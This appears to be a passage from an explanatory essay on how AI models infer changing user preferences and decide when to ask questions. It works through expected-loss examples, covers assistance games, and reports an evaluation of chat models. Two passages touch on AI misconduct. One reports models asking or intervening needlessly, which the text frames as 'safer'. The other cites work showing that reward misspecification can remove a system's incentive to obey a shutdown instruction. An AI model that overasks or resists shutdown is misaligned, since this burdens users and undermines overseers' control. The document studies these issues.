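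More sophisticated methods face the same trade-off. *SPRInG* (2026) retrains a user's model only on interactions that look new relative to what it has already learned, but a lapse also looks new. *PREFER* (2026) simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one topic to another, and both learners it tested adapted late. Some delay is unavoidable because a system receives feedback only after it has acted.

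An engineer who has the whole record of behaviour can treat preferences as fixed unless the record rules that out, and look for the fewest changes that explain it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an exact algorithm for this. The algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards, extending the current period for as long as one fixed reward function can explain the behaviour. When none can, it marks a change and starts a new period.

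The method needs a great deal of data. In a simulated grid of 25 squares, the reward changed five times during a run of 50 steps. The algorithm found all five changes when it knew exactly how likely each action was. When it had to estimate this from recorded runs, it needed 8 million runs to find them all. With a million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. When it was wrong, it always found too few changes, so it would make a user's tastes look more stable than they were. Choosing lunch is much simpler and would need less data, but as with the mice, the method relies on many runs that all go through the same changes.

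A change-point detector would also report a change when someone is still learning, even though what they want stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recovers one fixed reward function from such a learner's changing behaviour.

### When to ask

The right response to a surprising choice depends on its cause. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests using the earlier preferences if someone gave in to temptation, and the new ones if they have fallen ill or become a parent. A system rarely knows the cause straight away, but it can assign probabilities to several explanations and ask the person when the answer is worth the interruption.

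Suppose acting wrongly causes a loss of 10, asking causes a loss of 1, and the person answers correctly. The system should then ask when the chance of an exception is above 10 per cent, the point at which acting as usual and asking have the same expected loss. If the chance is 20 per cent, acting as usual has an expected loss of 2, so the system should ask. If it is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.5, so the system should act as usual.

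The threshold falls if one answer settles many decisions. If Ana's reply would also cover her next 20 lunches, 200 units are at stake and it is worth asking at any chance above 0.5 per cent. The threshold rises if answers are unreliable. If she gives the wrong answer 14 per cent of the time, asking loses 1 unit plus an expected 1.4 from acting on a wrong reply. That total of 2.4 exceeds the expected loss of 2 from acting without asking at a 20 per cent chance of an exception. Asking is therefore least useful for the close calls on which people contradict themselves, unless the question can help them think.

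Often the system can act without knowing which explanation is right. Suppose Ana has ordered soup for months and then orders a sandwich on two hot days in a row. Before those two orders, the assistant assigned a probability of 90 per cent to a steady preference for soup with lapses on one day in ten, 5 per cent to a lasting switch to sandwiches beginning that week, and 5 per cent to a dislike of soup in hot weather. Two lapses in a row have a probability of 1 per cent, while the other two explanations predict both sandwiches. The updated probabilities are about 8 per cent for lapses and 46 per cent for each of the others. On a third hot day, a sandwich is wrong only if the first two were lapses, so the assistant can serve one without asking. When the weather cools, soup and sandwiches are almost equally likely to be right, so the assistant should ask.

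### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, the system is built to calculate whether to ask the human a question. The standard version is the cooperative game between a human and a robot that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in 2016. The robot assigns a probability to each reward function the human might have, updates the probabilities after everything the human does, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Asking brings no reward by itself, but the answer can improve later actions, so the robot asks when it is uncertain enough and the stakes are high enough. The human also has a reason to teach the robot. For example, Ana might order a curry she likes slightly less than soup because it shows the assistant more about how much spice she enjoys.

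All of this depends on the robot's model of the human. Suppose an assistant starts from a Beta(8, 2) prior, sees Ana order soup 80 times and assumes that her preference is fixed. It puts the chance that she wants a sandwich at 2/90, or about 2 per cent, so it doesn't ask. If she then switches for good, its estimate passes 10 per cent only after she has ordered eight sandwiches. If the assistant already places the orders itself, it doesn't see her order any sandwiches and may never ask. It loses the uncertainty that was supposed to keep it cautious because its model leaves out the possibility of change.

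Restoring the possibility of a lasting change to the assistant's model helps. If the assistant allows a 0.5 per cent chance of such a change on each working day, the chance that Ana has changed passes 10 per cent after 22 working days without news, and the assistant will check with her about once a month. But this covers only the kinds of error that the designer has thought of. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that mistakes in how a system represents possible rewards can remove its incentive to obey even a shutdown instruction, because it no longer treats the instruction as useful information about what people want.

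### Whether language models ask when they should

Chat assistants do not usually solve an assistance game, so their tendency to ask questions must come from training and instructions. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency with 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching pairs. In some puzzles, a preference or the group's objective was missing. The model was supposed to act if one option was acceptable whatever the missing information was, and to ask otherwise. In other puzzles, the request was impossible, and the model was supposed to suggest relaxing a constraint. The puzzles came in pairs that differed in whether the model needed to intervene.

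GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 93 per cent of puzzles, but got both halves right in only 86 per cent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in puzzles where it could simply have acted, as did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. These models nearly always recognised when they needed to intervene, but often intervened when they didn't need to. Asking too often is safer than asking too rarely, although people may stop reading the questions.

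In everyday requests, models seem to err in the other direction. The newest models tested on stored preferences, such as the preference for hand-poured coffee, usually applied them even where they did not fit. The puzzles state every possibility, whereas in conversation the model has to notice a possible exception itself. The puzzles also contain no probabilities. The rule that Li and colleagues use requires the model to ask whenever two possibilities call for different actions, even if one is very unlikely, but with the costs above, an assistant should ignore a 5 per cent chance.

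Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which 29 per cent of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a response that fit the user worse than a generic one would have. The wording of the instructions also matters. When Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what a complete answer had to contain on a separate set of puzzles, the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right rose from 77 to 98 per cent. At least part of the tendency to ask needlessly therefore comes from how developers phrase the task, which they can change without retraining the model.
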